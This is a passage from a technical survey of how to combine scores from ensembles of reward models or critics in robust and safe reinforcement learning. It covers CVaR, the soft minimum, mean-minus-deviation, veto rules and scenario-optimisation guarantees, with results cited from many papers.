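For a fixed policy, the formula is made of straight segments that meet at the members' scores, so Javed and colleagues try each score as c and keep the best. They then sum the gradients of all members at or below that score, each with its full weight. When αN is not a whole number, this gives the highest-scoring of those members too much weight. With five equally credible members and α = 0.3, the second-lowest would get 2/3 instead of 1/3. The difference is small with many reward functions.

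The optimiser can also update the adversary's weights gradually instead of recalculating them at each step. It starts with equal weights and moves the option along the weighted average of the members' gradients. After each step, it multiplies each member's weight by exp(−η·si), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A member whose score stays low gains weight over many steps, so the direction no longer flips when two scores cross. If the scores are concave and the steps are small enough, the average of the options visited approaches the option with the highest minimum score, although the latest option may keep circling it. Limiting each weight to 1/(αN) adapts the method to CVaR.

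### Smoothing and its price

The soft minimum replaces the kink with a curve. Its value is never below the minimum, and it exceeds the minimum by at most (ln N)/k. To see why, note that the average of the N terms exp(−k·si) is at most its largest term, exp(−k·s(1)), and at least that term divided by N. Taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

s(1) ≤ soft minimum ≤ s(1) + (ln N)/k.

The upper bound is nearly exact when one member is far below the rest, as in option B. It also follows from the bounds that the option with the highest soft minimum has a hard minimum within (ln N)/k of the best attainable. Lin and colleagues add the exponentials without dividing by N, which for scores gives a value slightly below the minimum, not above it. The two versions differ by a constant, so they have the same gradients and the same best options.

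For the soft minimum of five members' scores to come within 0.1 of the true minimum, the bound requires k = 16, and for 0.01 it requires k = 161. But near a tie, the gradient of the soft minimum changes at a rate proportional to k, so the steps must shrink as k grows. With k = 5 and a step size of 0.1, x in the example settles at −2.38, where the lowest score is 4.62 instead of the best possible 4.67. Above k = 10, the same step size is too large, and x swings back and forth across the peak as it did under the hard minimum.

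*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of weights, with a sharp setting amplifying small differences between objectives and a gentle one compressing them. If two members' scores differ by 0.1, the lower-scoring member gets 1.1 times the other's weight at k = 1 but about 22,000 times at k = 100. A designer can start with a small k and raise it during training, as Montero and colleagues did.

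### Mean against minimum in gradient-based design

Trabucco and colleagues compared the mean and the hard minimum in 2022. For each task, they trained five models on the recorded designs, then ran 200 steps of gradient ascent on the ensemble's mean or minimum, starting from each of the 128 best recorded designs. Each method's result is the true score of the best of its 128 final designs, scaled so that the best design in a larger dataset withheld from the algorithm scores 1.

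Kolli repeated the comparison on five of the tasks with six models, each trained on a different subset of the data. Qian and colleagues list further results for five tasks, taken mostly from earlier work.

| Task | Trabucco and colleagues: mean, minimum | Kolli: mean, minimum | Qian and colleagues: mean, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.986, 0.984 | 0.973, 0.976 | 0.985, 0.979 |
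| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.645, 0.649 | 0.754, 0.726 | 0.633, 0.632 |
| Drug molecule | 0.652, 0.653 | 0.777, 0.788 | – |
| Neural network design | 0.433, 0.433 | – | – |
| Superconductor | 0.499, 0.506 | – | 0.508, 0.514 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.445, 0.479 | 0.944, 0.977 | 0.306, 0.282 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.892, 0.889 | – | 0.875, 0.884 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 1.586, 1.391 | 2.829, 3.040 | – |

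Neither the mean nor the minimum wins consistently. The two are within one standard deviation of each other on every task reported by Trabucco and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues. Kolli reports the minimum ahead on four of five tasks but gives no run-to-run variation, so that lead may be chance. Trabucco and colleagues also print identical figures for the mean and for an unrelated method on the superconductor task and both robot-body tasks, so one of those two rows probably contains a copying error.

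The experimental setup mattered more than the choice of rule. Trabucco and colleagues warn that gradient ascent is sensitive to the number of steps and to how the designs are normalised. In their tests on the Ant task, ascent overoptimised under both rules and produced no design as good as the best recorded one, which scored 0.565. Kolli used different models and step sizes and improved on the recorded designs under both rules.

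Scoring a method by the best of its 128 designs is also lenient, because a method can do well with one good design and 127 bad ones, so Kolli also reported the median design. By median, the minimum beat the mean on two tasks and lost on three, including the drug molecule task, where the minimum scored 0.685 and the mean 0.770. MGDA produced the best single Hopper controller, at 3.579, and the best median on the Ant task. CAGrad had the best median on both DNA tasks.

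The order of the mean and the minimum in published rankings can change with the set of competing methods alone. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives the mean an average rank of 10.6 among 22 methods and the minimum 11.2. Qian and colleagues give them 11.8 and 11.6 among 25, which reverses the order. The scores for both rules are identical in the two papers because both took them from the same earlier study.

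Qian and colleagues' method, which had the best average rank (3.1) of the 25, uses an ensemble's gradient more loosely. It builds improvement paths from recorded designs and trains a generative model on them. At each step of a path, it prefers designs that lie in the direction of the mean's gradient, but this preference is weaker where the ten members disagree. The standard deviation therefore controls how closely the search follows the gradient rather than penalising the score.

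### How CVaR gradients waste samples

CVaR gives no weight to scores outside the worst group. In a small ensemble this wastes little, since the optimiser computes all N scores anyway. It wastes much more when the scores come from sampled episodes of an agent's behaviour. *EPOpt* (2016) trained robot controllers on an ensemble of simulators and, to raise CVaR, updated the policy using only a subset of the episodes. Javed and colleagues avoid most of this waste by scoring every episode under all N reward functions. They keep every episode and discard only the better-scoring reward functions.

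Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, study CVaR over the episodes themselves. With 20 episodes per update and α = 0.1, each update uses only the two worst. Good episodes never contribute, a problem earlier researchers named "blindness to success". The standard gradient estimate also vanishes if all the worst episodes have the same return, because it multiplies each one's contribution by its return minus the α quantile, which is then zero. An ensemble with a separate gradient for each member avoids the vanishing gradient, since ties leave the weights at 1/w.

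In Luo and Delage's maze test, a short path to the goal crosses a square with a highly variable reward, and a longer path avoids it. Training with the plain CVaR gradient failed to produce a reasonable policy, which they attribute to a flat lower tail of returns during early exploration. They add a second gradient based on the quantiles below α, which average to CVaR, and they learn an estimate of these quantiles so that every episode can contribute. The combined method quickly learned the longer path. On a simulated moon lander, it was the only method tested that came close to always landing on the side without random rewards. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but the extra term can be faded out during training, leaving the ordinary CVaR method.

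*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) addresses the same blindness in stopping problems, such as deciding when to sell an asset. It uses a soft penalty at each time step, gradually changes the tail level during training, and estimates the quantile from each batch without a separate network.

A rule based on the mean and the standard deviation uses every sample. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) aims to keep the probability that an agent's total cost exceeds a limit at or below ε. Cantelli's inequality guarantees this for any distribution if the mean cost plus √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations is within the limit. This is mean-minus-deviation applied to costs, and ε = 0.02 gives λ = 7. The paper compares the variance of each gradient estimate with the squared length of the true gradient. For CVaR, this ratio scales as 1/(εN), where N is the number of episodes.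 For the Cantelli rule, it scales as 1/(fN), where f is the probability that an episode has any cost at all. If every episode has some cost, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the CVaR gradient about ten times noisier by this measure but doesn't change the order of the Cantelli gradient's noise.

The Cantelli method's steadier gradient came with much more caution. On a simulated walking robot with a limited battery and ε = 0.02, the method exceeded the limit in 0.2 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 81, while a method with a CVaR constraint exceeded it in 3.8 per cent and earned 123. On a frozen-lake task, the Cantelli method exceeded the limit in 1.6 per cent of episodes and earned 0.67, compared with 2.0 per cent and 0.93 for the CVaR method. Tangri and Calliess attribute the Cantelli method's better safety record to both its caution and its stability, but their comparison does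 not separate the two.

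## Should members be combined for each action or for the whole policy?

A policy chooses actions in many situations, so a designer can apply an aggregation rule at two levels. The designer can combine the members' scores for each action and then average the results over situations. Alternatively, the designer can average each member's scores over situations to get that member's score for the whole policy, and then combine these averages.

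Suppose a policy meets two situations equally often. Member 1 scores its actions 10 and 0, and member 2 scores them 0 and 10. If we take the minimum for each action, the policy gets 0 in both situations, so its average is 0. If we first average each member's scores, both averages are 5, so the minimum is 5.

The average of the minima never exceeds the minimum of the averages. In every situation the minimum is at most any given member's score, so the average of the minima is at most that member's average. This holds for every member, including the one with the lowest average. The adversary described earlier can choose new weights in every situation if members are combined for each action, but must keep one set of weights if they are combined for the whole policy. The inequality therefore also holds for CVaR, the soft minimum and mean-minus-deviation. It can fail for the quantile rule, which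 is not concave. In the earlier example with zeros and sevens, the second-lowest score would be 7 for each action but 3.5 for the whole policy.

If one member is right about every situation, the true average in the first example is 5, whichever member it is. The average could be 0 only if neither member were right about every situation. Combining for each action makes more sense if different members may be right in different situations, or if every action has to be acceptable on its own.

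### Blocking an action or objecting to a record

Suppose a risky action in situation 1 scores 10 under member 1 and −6 under member 2, while a safe action scores 2 under both. In situation 2, the only available action scores 4 under member 1 and 20 under member 2. If we take the minimum for each action, the safe action wins by 2 to −6, and member 2's score alone is enough to rule out the risky one. If we instead average each member's scores across both situations and then take the minimum, the risky action gives averages of 7 and 7 and the safe one gives 3 and 11, so the risky action wins by 7 to 3. Member 2's high score in situation 2 now makes up for its low score for the risky action in situation 1.

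*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stricter version, combining members for each action. Four critics estimate the action's future costs, and the method subtracts the highest estimate from the agent's remaining cost budget. If 10 units remain and the estimates are 4, 4, 4 and 12, the safety margin is −2 because of one critic. The paper describes using the highest estimate as a heuristic that makes underestimated costs less likely.

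Averaging can hide bad actions even when there is only one scorer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They study language models trained to keep the average harmfulness score of their responses at or below zero. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. Training that penalized each response for any score above zero, and gave no credit for scores below zero, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

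*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects limits on individual responses because training would then focus on the single worst violation, which it considers brittle. Its method penalises the average cost when that exceeds the limit, so it would not penalise the pair in the example. The objection is weaker against the method of Peng and colleagues, which averages the violations, so one extreme response contributes only its share of the average.

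### How penalties accumulate

Training usually builds a critic's estimate of future reward one step at a time. The target for an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next action, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A designer can put caution into every one of these steps. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty each time it updates an estimate. With discounting, a constant penalty p then lowers the value of the first action by

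p + γp + γ²p + … = p/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 100p, and at γ = 0.995 it is 200p. A penalty that looks negligible for one action can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose the only reward is 1, at a goal 300 steps away. At γ = 0.99 its discounted value at the start is 0.049, while the discounted penalties along the way add up to about 95p. If p is above about 0.0005, the agent does better by staying somewhere familiar, with no penalty and no reward.

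A designer who changes the discount factor may therefore need to change the penalty too. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* raises γ from 0.99 to 0.995 on its humanoid mazes and its giant ant maze, but drops the penalty only on the humanoid mazes.

Adding up per-step penalties can greatly overstate how much the members disagree about a policy. Suppose that their predictions of each step's reward have a standard deviation of 1, and that each member's errors are independent from step to step. Because the errors partly cancel, the members' discounted returns have a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), or 7.1 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting one standard deviation at every step lowers the estimated return by 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The two figures agree only if each member makes the same error at every step.

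### Shared and independent targets

When training an ensemble of critics, the designer must also choose which estimate of the next action's value each critic learns from. With a shared target, the designer combines all the critics' estimates into one cautious estimate and trains every critic towards it. An and colleagues' SAC-N does this by taking the minimum. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate, and the designer combines the critics only when improving the policy.

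Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argued that shared targets distort the uncertainty estimate. Their analysis uses idealised, infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Let e be the part of a critic's predictions for the next actions that comes from those weights and that training on the data does not correct. Learning step by step multiplies e by a matrix

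B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …,

where C describes how values learned for recorded actions carry over to predictions for the next actions. After many steps, the penalties are

- √E[(Be)²] with independent targets,
- B · √E[e²] with shared targets,

where E is the average over critics and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Independent targets carry each critic's error through all the steps and then measure the spread. Shared targets measure the spread at one step and then carry that number through the steps.

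If B has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, for the same reason that the total of 100 was larger than 7.1. But C can have negative entries, because raising the prediction for one action may lower it for another. Suppose the row of B for some action is (1, −0.8) and the two errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which raises the estimate instead of lowering it. The independent penalty is √(1 + 0.64 · 4) = 1.89, and it can't be negative because it is a standard deviation.

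Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a toy simulation 1,000 times with linear critics, random states and actions, and five episodes of five steps. They discarded runs in which the calculation might diverge and found a bonus for at least one action in 221 runs. This shows that the problem can occur without infinitely wide networks, but not how often it occurs in realistic tasks.

They then built MSG, an algorithm that trains critics with independent targets and improves the policy using mean-minus-deviation with λ = 4 or 8. Both values of λ are above √3, so with four critics the combined score is lower than any critic's own score whenever the critics disagree. On some datasets MSG also needs a term that lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

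The clearest results came from mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a distant corner. The recordings show it walking along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is at the goal. On the two datasets from the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL, the best earlier method, scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely on the mazes, with either four or 64 critics and with either the minimum or mean-minus-deviation, although the code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

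On simpler walking and hopping tasks, shared targets with mean-minus-deviation did worse than a single critic. Increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 didn't change MSG's performance but sharply reduced the shared minimum's on 7 of 12 datasets. The evidence on the shared minimum with four critics is unclear, because it is level with MSG in the main text but far behind in an appendix. In the maze tests, Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran the shared versions with only two random seeds per setting, compared with five for MSG.

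Using separate networks slowed training to 64 per cent of the speed of a single critic with four networks, and to 11 per cent with 64. A version in which 64 critics shared all but their last layer ran at 88 per cent, but it and the other designs that saved compute were unreliable on the mazes.

### Later practice

Researchers still use both shared and independent targets. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the shared minimum for simulated walking robots, which they consider better there, and independent targets for the ant mazes. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) adopts MSG's independent targets, with ten critics and λ = 4 or 6, for learning from partly corrupted data. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning* (2026) trains its critics towards a shared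 target.

Shared targets can produce excessive pessimism, which is how Wen and colleagues explain the failure on the mazes, or hidden optimism, which Ghasemipour and colleagues found. The maze scores alone do not show which was responsible, but the example of a single reward 300 steps away suggests that excessive pessimism is at least a likely cause.

Bai and colleagues use a design between the two. Each critic learns from its own estimate of the next action's value, but every target also subtracts a penalty proportional to the critics' standard deviation. Using separate estimates preserves the critics' long-term disagreements, but the penalty accumulates over time. If the critics consistently disagree about each step's reward with a standard deviation of 0.1, their values at γ = 0.99 have a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting 10 at every later step would lower the value by 990 in total,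 after discounting. A coefficient of 0.01 in every target therefore has about the same effect as a coefficient of 1 applied once at the end.

### One minimum for each policy

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this accumulation by applying caution only at the starting state. For each policy, the method considers all the value functions that fit the data, meaning that the value of each recorded action roughly equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, then selects the policy with the highest score. The pessimistic Bayesian agent, a theoretical design, also applies its minimum to whole policies.

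The consistency requirement limits pessimism because one function has to fit all the recorded steps together. For problems with few actions and values that are linear in d features, Xie and colleagues prove that their method needs less data than an earlier method with step-by-step penalties, by a factor of order d. Their exact method is too slow to use because it searches over all policies and value functions, but they also give a practical approximation with slightly weaker guarantees.

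### CVaR over simulators

*EPOpt* applies CVaR to complete episodes. In each round it draws 240 simulators with different physical properties, such as mass and friction, and runs the policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each. A simulator's properties stay fixed throughout its episode. It then ranks the episodes by total reward and updates the policy using only the worst 10 per cent, or 24 episodes. Early in training it uses all 240, because discarding the good episodes from the start made learning unstable.

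A simulated one-legged hopper controlled by a policy trained with a single body mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when its mass was even slightly different. The *EPOpt* policy, trained on masses centred on 6, worked across the whole range from 3 to 9 with almost no loss of performance at any one mass. A policy trained on an ensemble that varied friction and other properties but kept the mass at 6 also worked across a broad, though narrower, range of masses.

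With one episode per simulator, a low total may reflect an unlucky starting position as well as difficult physics, so the 24 worst episodes only approximately identify the 24 worst simulators. Foffano and colleagues describe the corresponding adversary, which has one budget for changing the probabilities of whole episodes rather than a new budget at every step.

### CVaR over reward functions

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies CVaR when the dynamics are known but the reward function is not. Its method, BROIL, samples reward functions according to how well they explain a demonstrator's behaviour. Each sampled function is a member that scores a whole policy by its expected total reward. BROIL then maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR of these scores, the same objective that Javed and colleagues later optimised by policy gradients.

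It describes a policy by the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. A member's total is found by multiplying each frequency by that member's reward for the state and action, then adding the results. These totals are linear in the frequencies, and so are the constraints that link visits to a state with arrivals from other states, so combining them with the target-score formula for CVaR gives a linear programme.

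In one test, an agent decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing costs little on average but carries a growing risk of very high costs. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and used CVaR for the worst 1 per cent (20 functions). The policy with the best mean never replaced parts, while the policy with the best CVaR always replaced them in the oldest of four states and replaced them with some probability in the two states before it.

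Randomising can help only if each member's scores are averaged over the random choice before the rule combines them. If one action scores 10 under the first member and 0 under the second, and another scores 0 and 10, both have a minimum of 0. A policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss averages 5 under each member, so its minimum is 5.

The choice of zero point also matters here. In a small grid world used by Brown and colleagues, the demonstrator stayed on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares uncertain. Maximising the CVaR of total reward produced a policy that took a short cut through a red square. When they subtracted the demonstrator's total from the policy's under each reward function before computing CVaR, the resulting policy avoided red squares entirely.

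### What policy-level combination requires

Combining scores for one action requires only the members' scores for that action. *EPOpt* also requires simulators that can run complete episodes. BROIL requires a probability distribution over reward functions, and obtaining one usually means solving the planning problem many times. Its linear programme also requires a model of how actions change the state. Javed and colleagues removed this last requirement by estimating each member's total from sampled episodes, which takes more computation but no extra experience.

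Policy-level combination also depends on how often each situation occurs. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, the risky one won because the two situations were equally common. If situation 1 makes up more than two-thirds of cases, member 2's high score in situation 2 no longer makes up for its low score in situation 1, and the safe action wins at both the action and policy levels.

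## Which veto does each rule amount to?

A designer can rank options by their combined score, or set a pass mark and allow only the options whose combined score reaches it. With a pass mark, the aggregation rule determines which members can block an option. A group of members has a veto if an option is blocked whenever they all score it below the pass mark, whatever the other members' scores are.

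### Who can block an option

Under the hard minimum, an option passes only if every member passes it, so any single member can veto it. Under the k-th lowest score, any k members can veto an option, no matter how far their scores fall below the pass mark. Both rules need only a pass or fail from each member, so each member can have its own pass mark and the scores don't need a common scale.

CVaR takes the size of objections into account. If it averages the w lowest scores, any w members who all score an option below the pass mark can veto it, because the average is then below the pass mark too. A smaller group can block an option only if its objections are severe enough. With w = 2 and a pass mark of 4, an option that one member scores 3 still passes if the next-lowest score is at least 5, but if that member scores it 0, the next-lowest score must be at least 8. If the pass mark is 6 and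 scores cannot exceed 10, one member can block the option alone by scoring it below 2, because the average would be below 6 even if the next-lowest score were 10.

The table applies a pass mark of 4 to option B, which has scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0. The fourth column gives the fifth member's lowest score at which B still passes, with the other four scores unchanged.

| Rule | B's combined score | Does B pass? | B fails if the fifth score is below | Who holds a veto over any option |
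|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | Yes | −12 | Only all five together |
| Hard minimum | 0 | No | 4 | Any one member |
| Quantile rule, second-lowest score | 7 | Yes | No such point | Any two |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 3.5 | No | 1 | Any two |
| Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | 3.14 | No | 1.46 | Any three |
| Mean-minus-variance, λ = 1 | −4.24 | No | 3.84 | Any one scoring below 3 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 1.61 | No | 2.41 | Any one scoring below 2.39 |

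Under CVaR and mean-minus-deviation, the fifth member's score blocks B, but it isn't a veto because the result also depends on the other scores. If the fourth member had given B an 8 instead of a 7, CVaR would be exactly 4 and B would pass.

The imaginary adversary explains the last column for every rule except the quantile rule. If the adversary can split all the weight equally among the members of a group, the combined score is at most the group's average plus the adversary's penalty. The group can therefore block any option that every member scores below the pass mark by more than the penalty. Under CVaR, a group can receive all the weight only if it makes up at least a share α of the ensemble, and there is then no penalty. Under mean-minus-deviation, the group must contain at least N/(1 + λ²) members, which is half the ensemble at λ = 1. Under the soft minimum, a group of any size j can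 receive all the weight, with a penalty of ln(N/j)/k. Under mean-minus-variance, the penalty is (N − j)/(4λj). In the table, these last two penalties are 1.61 and 1 for one member out of five.

Mean-minus-deviation can also block an option that no member scores low. At λ = 1 it blocks option C, although every member scores C above 4.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a veto by a fixed number of members. They asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges recognised over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. A veto by at least four judges rejected 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

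Before repairs, 9.7 per cent of verdicts were missing. A rule that counts objections is equivalent to one that requires a minimum number of approvals only when every member votes, because the first treats a missing verdict as approval and the second treats it as an objection.

### How a strict veto shrinks the permitted set

Suppose an agent must not interfere with what belongs to another agent. One reading of this prohibition covers what the other agent legally owns, another covers whatever it is using, and a third includes anything it has come to rely on. The designer may not know which reading is right, so each reading becomes an ensemble member that permits or forbids an action.

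If each of N readings independently forbids 5 per cent of actions, the share that all of them permit is 0.95^N, which is 36 per cent for 20 readings and only 0.6 per cent for 100.

A quantile rule that uses the eleventh-lowest of the 100 scores blocks an action only if more than ten readings forbid it. This rule would permit about 99 per cent of actions, because five readings forbid an action on average and more than ten rarely do. If each reading forbade 15 per cent of actions instead, the same rule would permit only about 10 per cent.

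Real readings overlap, since most of them would forbid plain theft. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of juries of language models, found that the dependence between judges' errors mattered more than the size of the jury. It models this dependence with a beta-binomial distribution, which also suits the readings. Each action has its own probability of being forbidden by a reading, and these probabilities average 5 per cent. If the correlation between readings is 0.2, an action that one reading forbids has a 24 per cent chance of being forbidden by another.

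| Overlap between readings | Any of 20 can block | Any of 100 can block | More than ten of 100 must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% permitted | 0.6% permitted | 99% permitted |
| Correlation 0.2 | 68% | 51% | 84% |
| Identical | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When objections overlap, the strict veto permits more actions, because several objections fall on the same action and one would have been enough to block it. In this example, the tolerant rule permits fewer, because concentrated objections are more likely to exceed ten on a single action.

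A strict veto can block more actions when objections don't overlap than when they are independent. If 20 readings each forbade a different 5 per cent of actions, they would forbid everything. The tolerant rule blocks an action only if at least eleven readings forbid it. Actions receive five objections on average, so the rule can block at most 5/11 of them, which leaves at least 54 per cent permitted however the objections are distributed.

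These percentages count all actions equally. An agent's task may involve only a few of them, and the permitted 0.6 per cent may include none that help.

### Why a strict veto needs a default action

If an agent has 100 independent readings and 100 unrelated actions to choose from, there is a 55 per cent chance that every action is forbidden by at least one reading. The agent then needs a default action, and the veto remains strict only if no reading forbids that default.

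Declining to answer is often a suitable default for a question-answering system. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a system that translates questions into database queries. It considers every translation rule consistent with its training examples and replies "don't know" unless they all agree. There may be infinitely many consistent rules, but the linear version of the method compares only two suitably randomised ones. If these agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

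Every answer the system gives is correct if the true rule is among its candidates. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, the system made no mistakes even though the data violated some of its assumptions, and it recovered 59 per cent of the complete queries. Allowing for errors in the training data adds candidate rules, so the system replies "don't know" more often.

Doing nothing is not always a safe default. If an agent already holds something that belongs to another agent, doing nothing means keeping it, which some readings of the prohibition forbid. The designer therefore has to check the default in every situation where the agent may need it.

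Some systems fall back on the least objectionable action instead. The strict version of the filter in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* removes every action whose highest cost estimate exceeds the remaining budget. If every action is over budget, the veto no longer applies and the filter chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost. The paper's preferred version makes over-budget actions less likely without removing them, partly because errors in the critics can make strict filtering unreliable. The two versions performed similarly in most of its tests.

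If the default is the zero point for every member's scores and the pass mark is zero, the hard minimum permits only actions that every member scores at least as high as the default. The default always passes, even if it is a bad action, because the test compares it with itself.

### What unanimous approval implies about other models

An ensemble contains only some of the plausible models, and a model outside it might object to an option that every member approves. Suppose a share v of all plausible models would object. If the designer fixes the option first and then draws N models at random, the chance that all of them approve is (1 − v)^N. This chance is below 5 per cent when v is greater than

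1 − 0.05^(1/N),

so unanimous approval rules out a larger objecting share at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 45 per cent for 5 members, 14 per cent for 20 and 3 per cent for 100.

For large N the limit is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients. If a complication has not occurred in 100 operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

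Tolerating objections weakens the conclusion. If exactly ten of 100 randomly drawn members object, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share that would object is about 16 per cent.

The limit applies only to the population from which the members came. Five reward models that differ only in their random seeds sample one training procedure, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on other data. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers from one language model to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them, or 13.4 per cent. Eight matching answers are good evidence of what the same model would answer next time, but the same misconception could be behind all of them.

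To try to expose such misconceptions, the same study retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of its wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of its correct ones. The study's system combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and declined to answer when the combined result was poor. On MedQA, it answered 55 per cent of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0 per cent.

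### When the optimiser searches for an option that passes

The 3/N limit also assumes that nobody used the members to choose the option. Suppose 3 per cent of all models would object to each of 1,000 options. Each option passes 100 random members with probability 0.97^100, or 4.8 per cent, so about 48 options should pass. To be 95 per cent confident about all 1,000 at once, the designer has to raise the limit from 3 to 9.4 per cent. For a million options, the limit is 15.5 per cent.

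When an option has continuous settings, the number of possible options is infinite and this calculation no longer works. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, solved the problem for a large class of cases with a method now called scenario optimisation. The optimiser finds the best option that satisfies N randomly drawn constraints. In an ensemble, each constraint is that one member must pass the option. On average, the share of all possible constraints that the chosen option violates is at most

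d/(N + 1),

where d is the number of settings.

For example, suppose each model accepts doses of a drug up to its own limit, and the optimiser picks the highest dose that all N models accept. This dose equals the lowest of the N limits. Another random model rejects it only if that model's limit is the lowest of all N + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1).

With more settings, we can draw N + 1 members and leave one out at random. If removing this member does not change the best option, the member must approve the option chosen without it. In a convex problem with d settings, there are at most d members whose removal can change the best option. The chance that the omitted member is one of them is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

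Calafiore and Campi's original formula requires d/(εβ) − 1 members to limit the objecting share to ε with confidence 1 − β, where d is the number of settings. For ten settings, a 5 per cent limit and 99.999 per cent confidence, it requires about 20 million members. Campi and Garatti later proved in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* that, with N members, the chance of the objecting share exceeding ε is at most the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. This bound lowers the requirement in the same example to 581 members.

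With one setting, the formula gives (1 − ε)^N, the same as for an option fixed in advance, so optimising a single setting doesn't weaken the guarantee. With 100 members, going from one setting to ten raises the 95 per cent limit from 3 to about 15 per cent. With five members and five settings, the limit is 99 per cent, so unanimous approval implies almost nothing about other models.

A simpler formula in Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, gives a sufficient number of members:

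N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

Extra confidence requires few extra members because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. With three settings and a 1 per cent limit, 5,206 members are enough for a failure probability of one in ten billion. Control engineers still use the approach, for example in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026).

These results require convexity, so if a member approves two options, it must also approve every mixture of them. Neural network scorers do not generally satisfy this, and a policy with millions of parameters would make d far larger than any ensemble. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) removed the convexity requirement by calculating the guarantee after the search. That guarantee depends on how many of the sampled scenarios are needed to reach the same decision, so a complicated policy can still get a useful guarantee if only a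 few members determine it.

The theory also assumes that some option satisfies any finite set of constraints. A default action that no model forbids would guarantee this.

### Searching while ignoring some objections

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, let the optimiser discard r of the N constraints and violate them. This corresponds to a quantile rule that tolerates r objections. For convex problems, the chance that more than a share ε of all models would object is at most

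C(r + d − 1, r) · P(at most r + d − 1 successes in N trials),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and each trial succeeds with probability ε. The first factor accounts for the optimiser's freedom to choose which constraints to discard. The bound holds however it chooses them, provided that the final option violates them all.

| 100 members, 95% confidence | No objections tolerated | Ten objections tolerated |
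|---|---|---|
| Option fixed in advance | 3% | 16% |
| Best option with one setting | 3% | 16% |
| Best option with ten settings | 15% | 43% |

Each figure is the largest share of all models that might still object. In the bottom right cell, 10 per cent of the ensemble members object, but the guarantee allows for more than 40 per cent of all models to do so.

In an example with five settings, Campi and Garatti looked for the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contained 2,000 random points. The strip was 6.08 units wide, with a guarantee that at most 1.7 per cent of future points would fall outside it. After they discarded 90 points, the width fell to 2.06 units and the guaranteed limit rose to 9.7 per cent. The first ten discards reduced the width by 1.76 units, more than any later group of ten did. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) studies which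 constraints to discard and obtains higher confidence with a randomised procedure.

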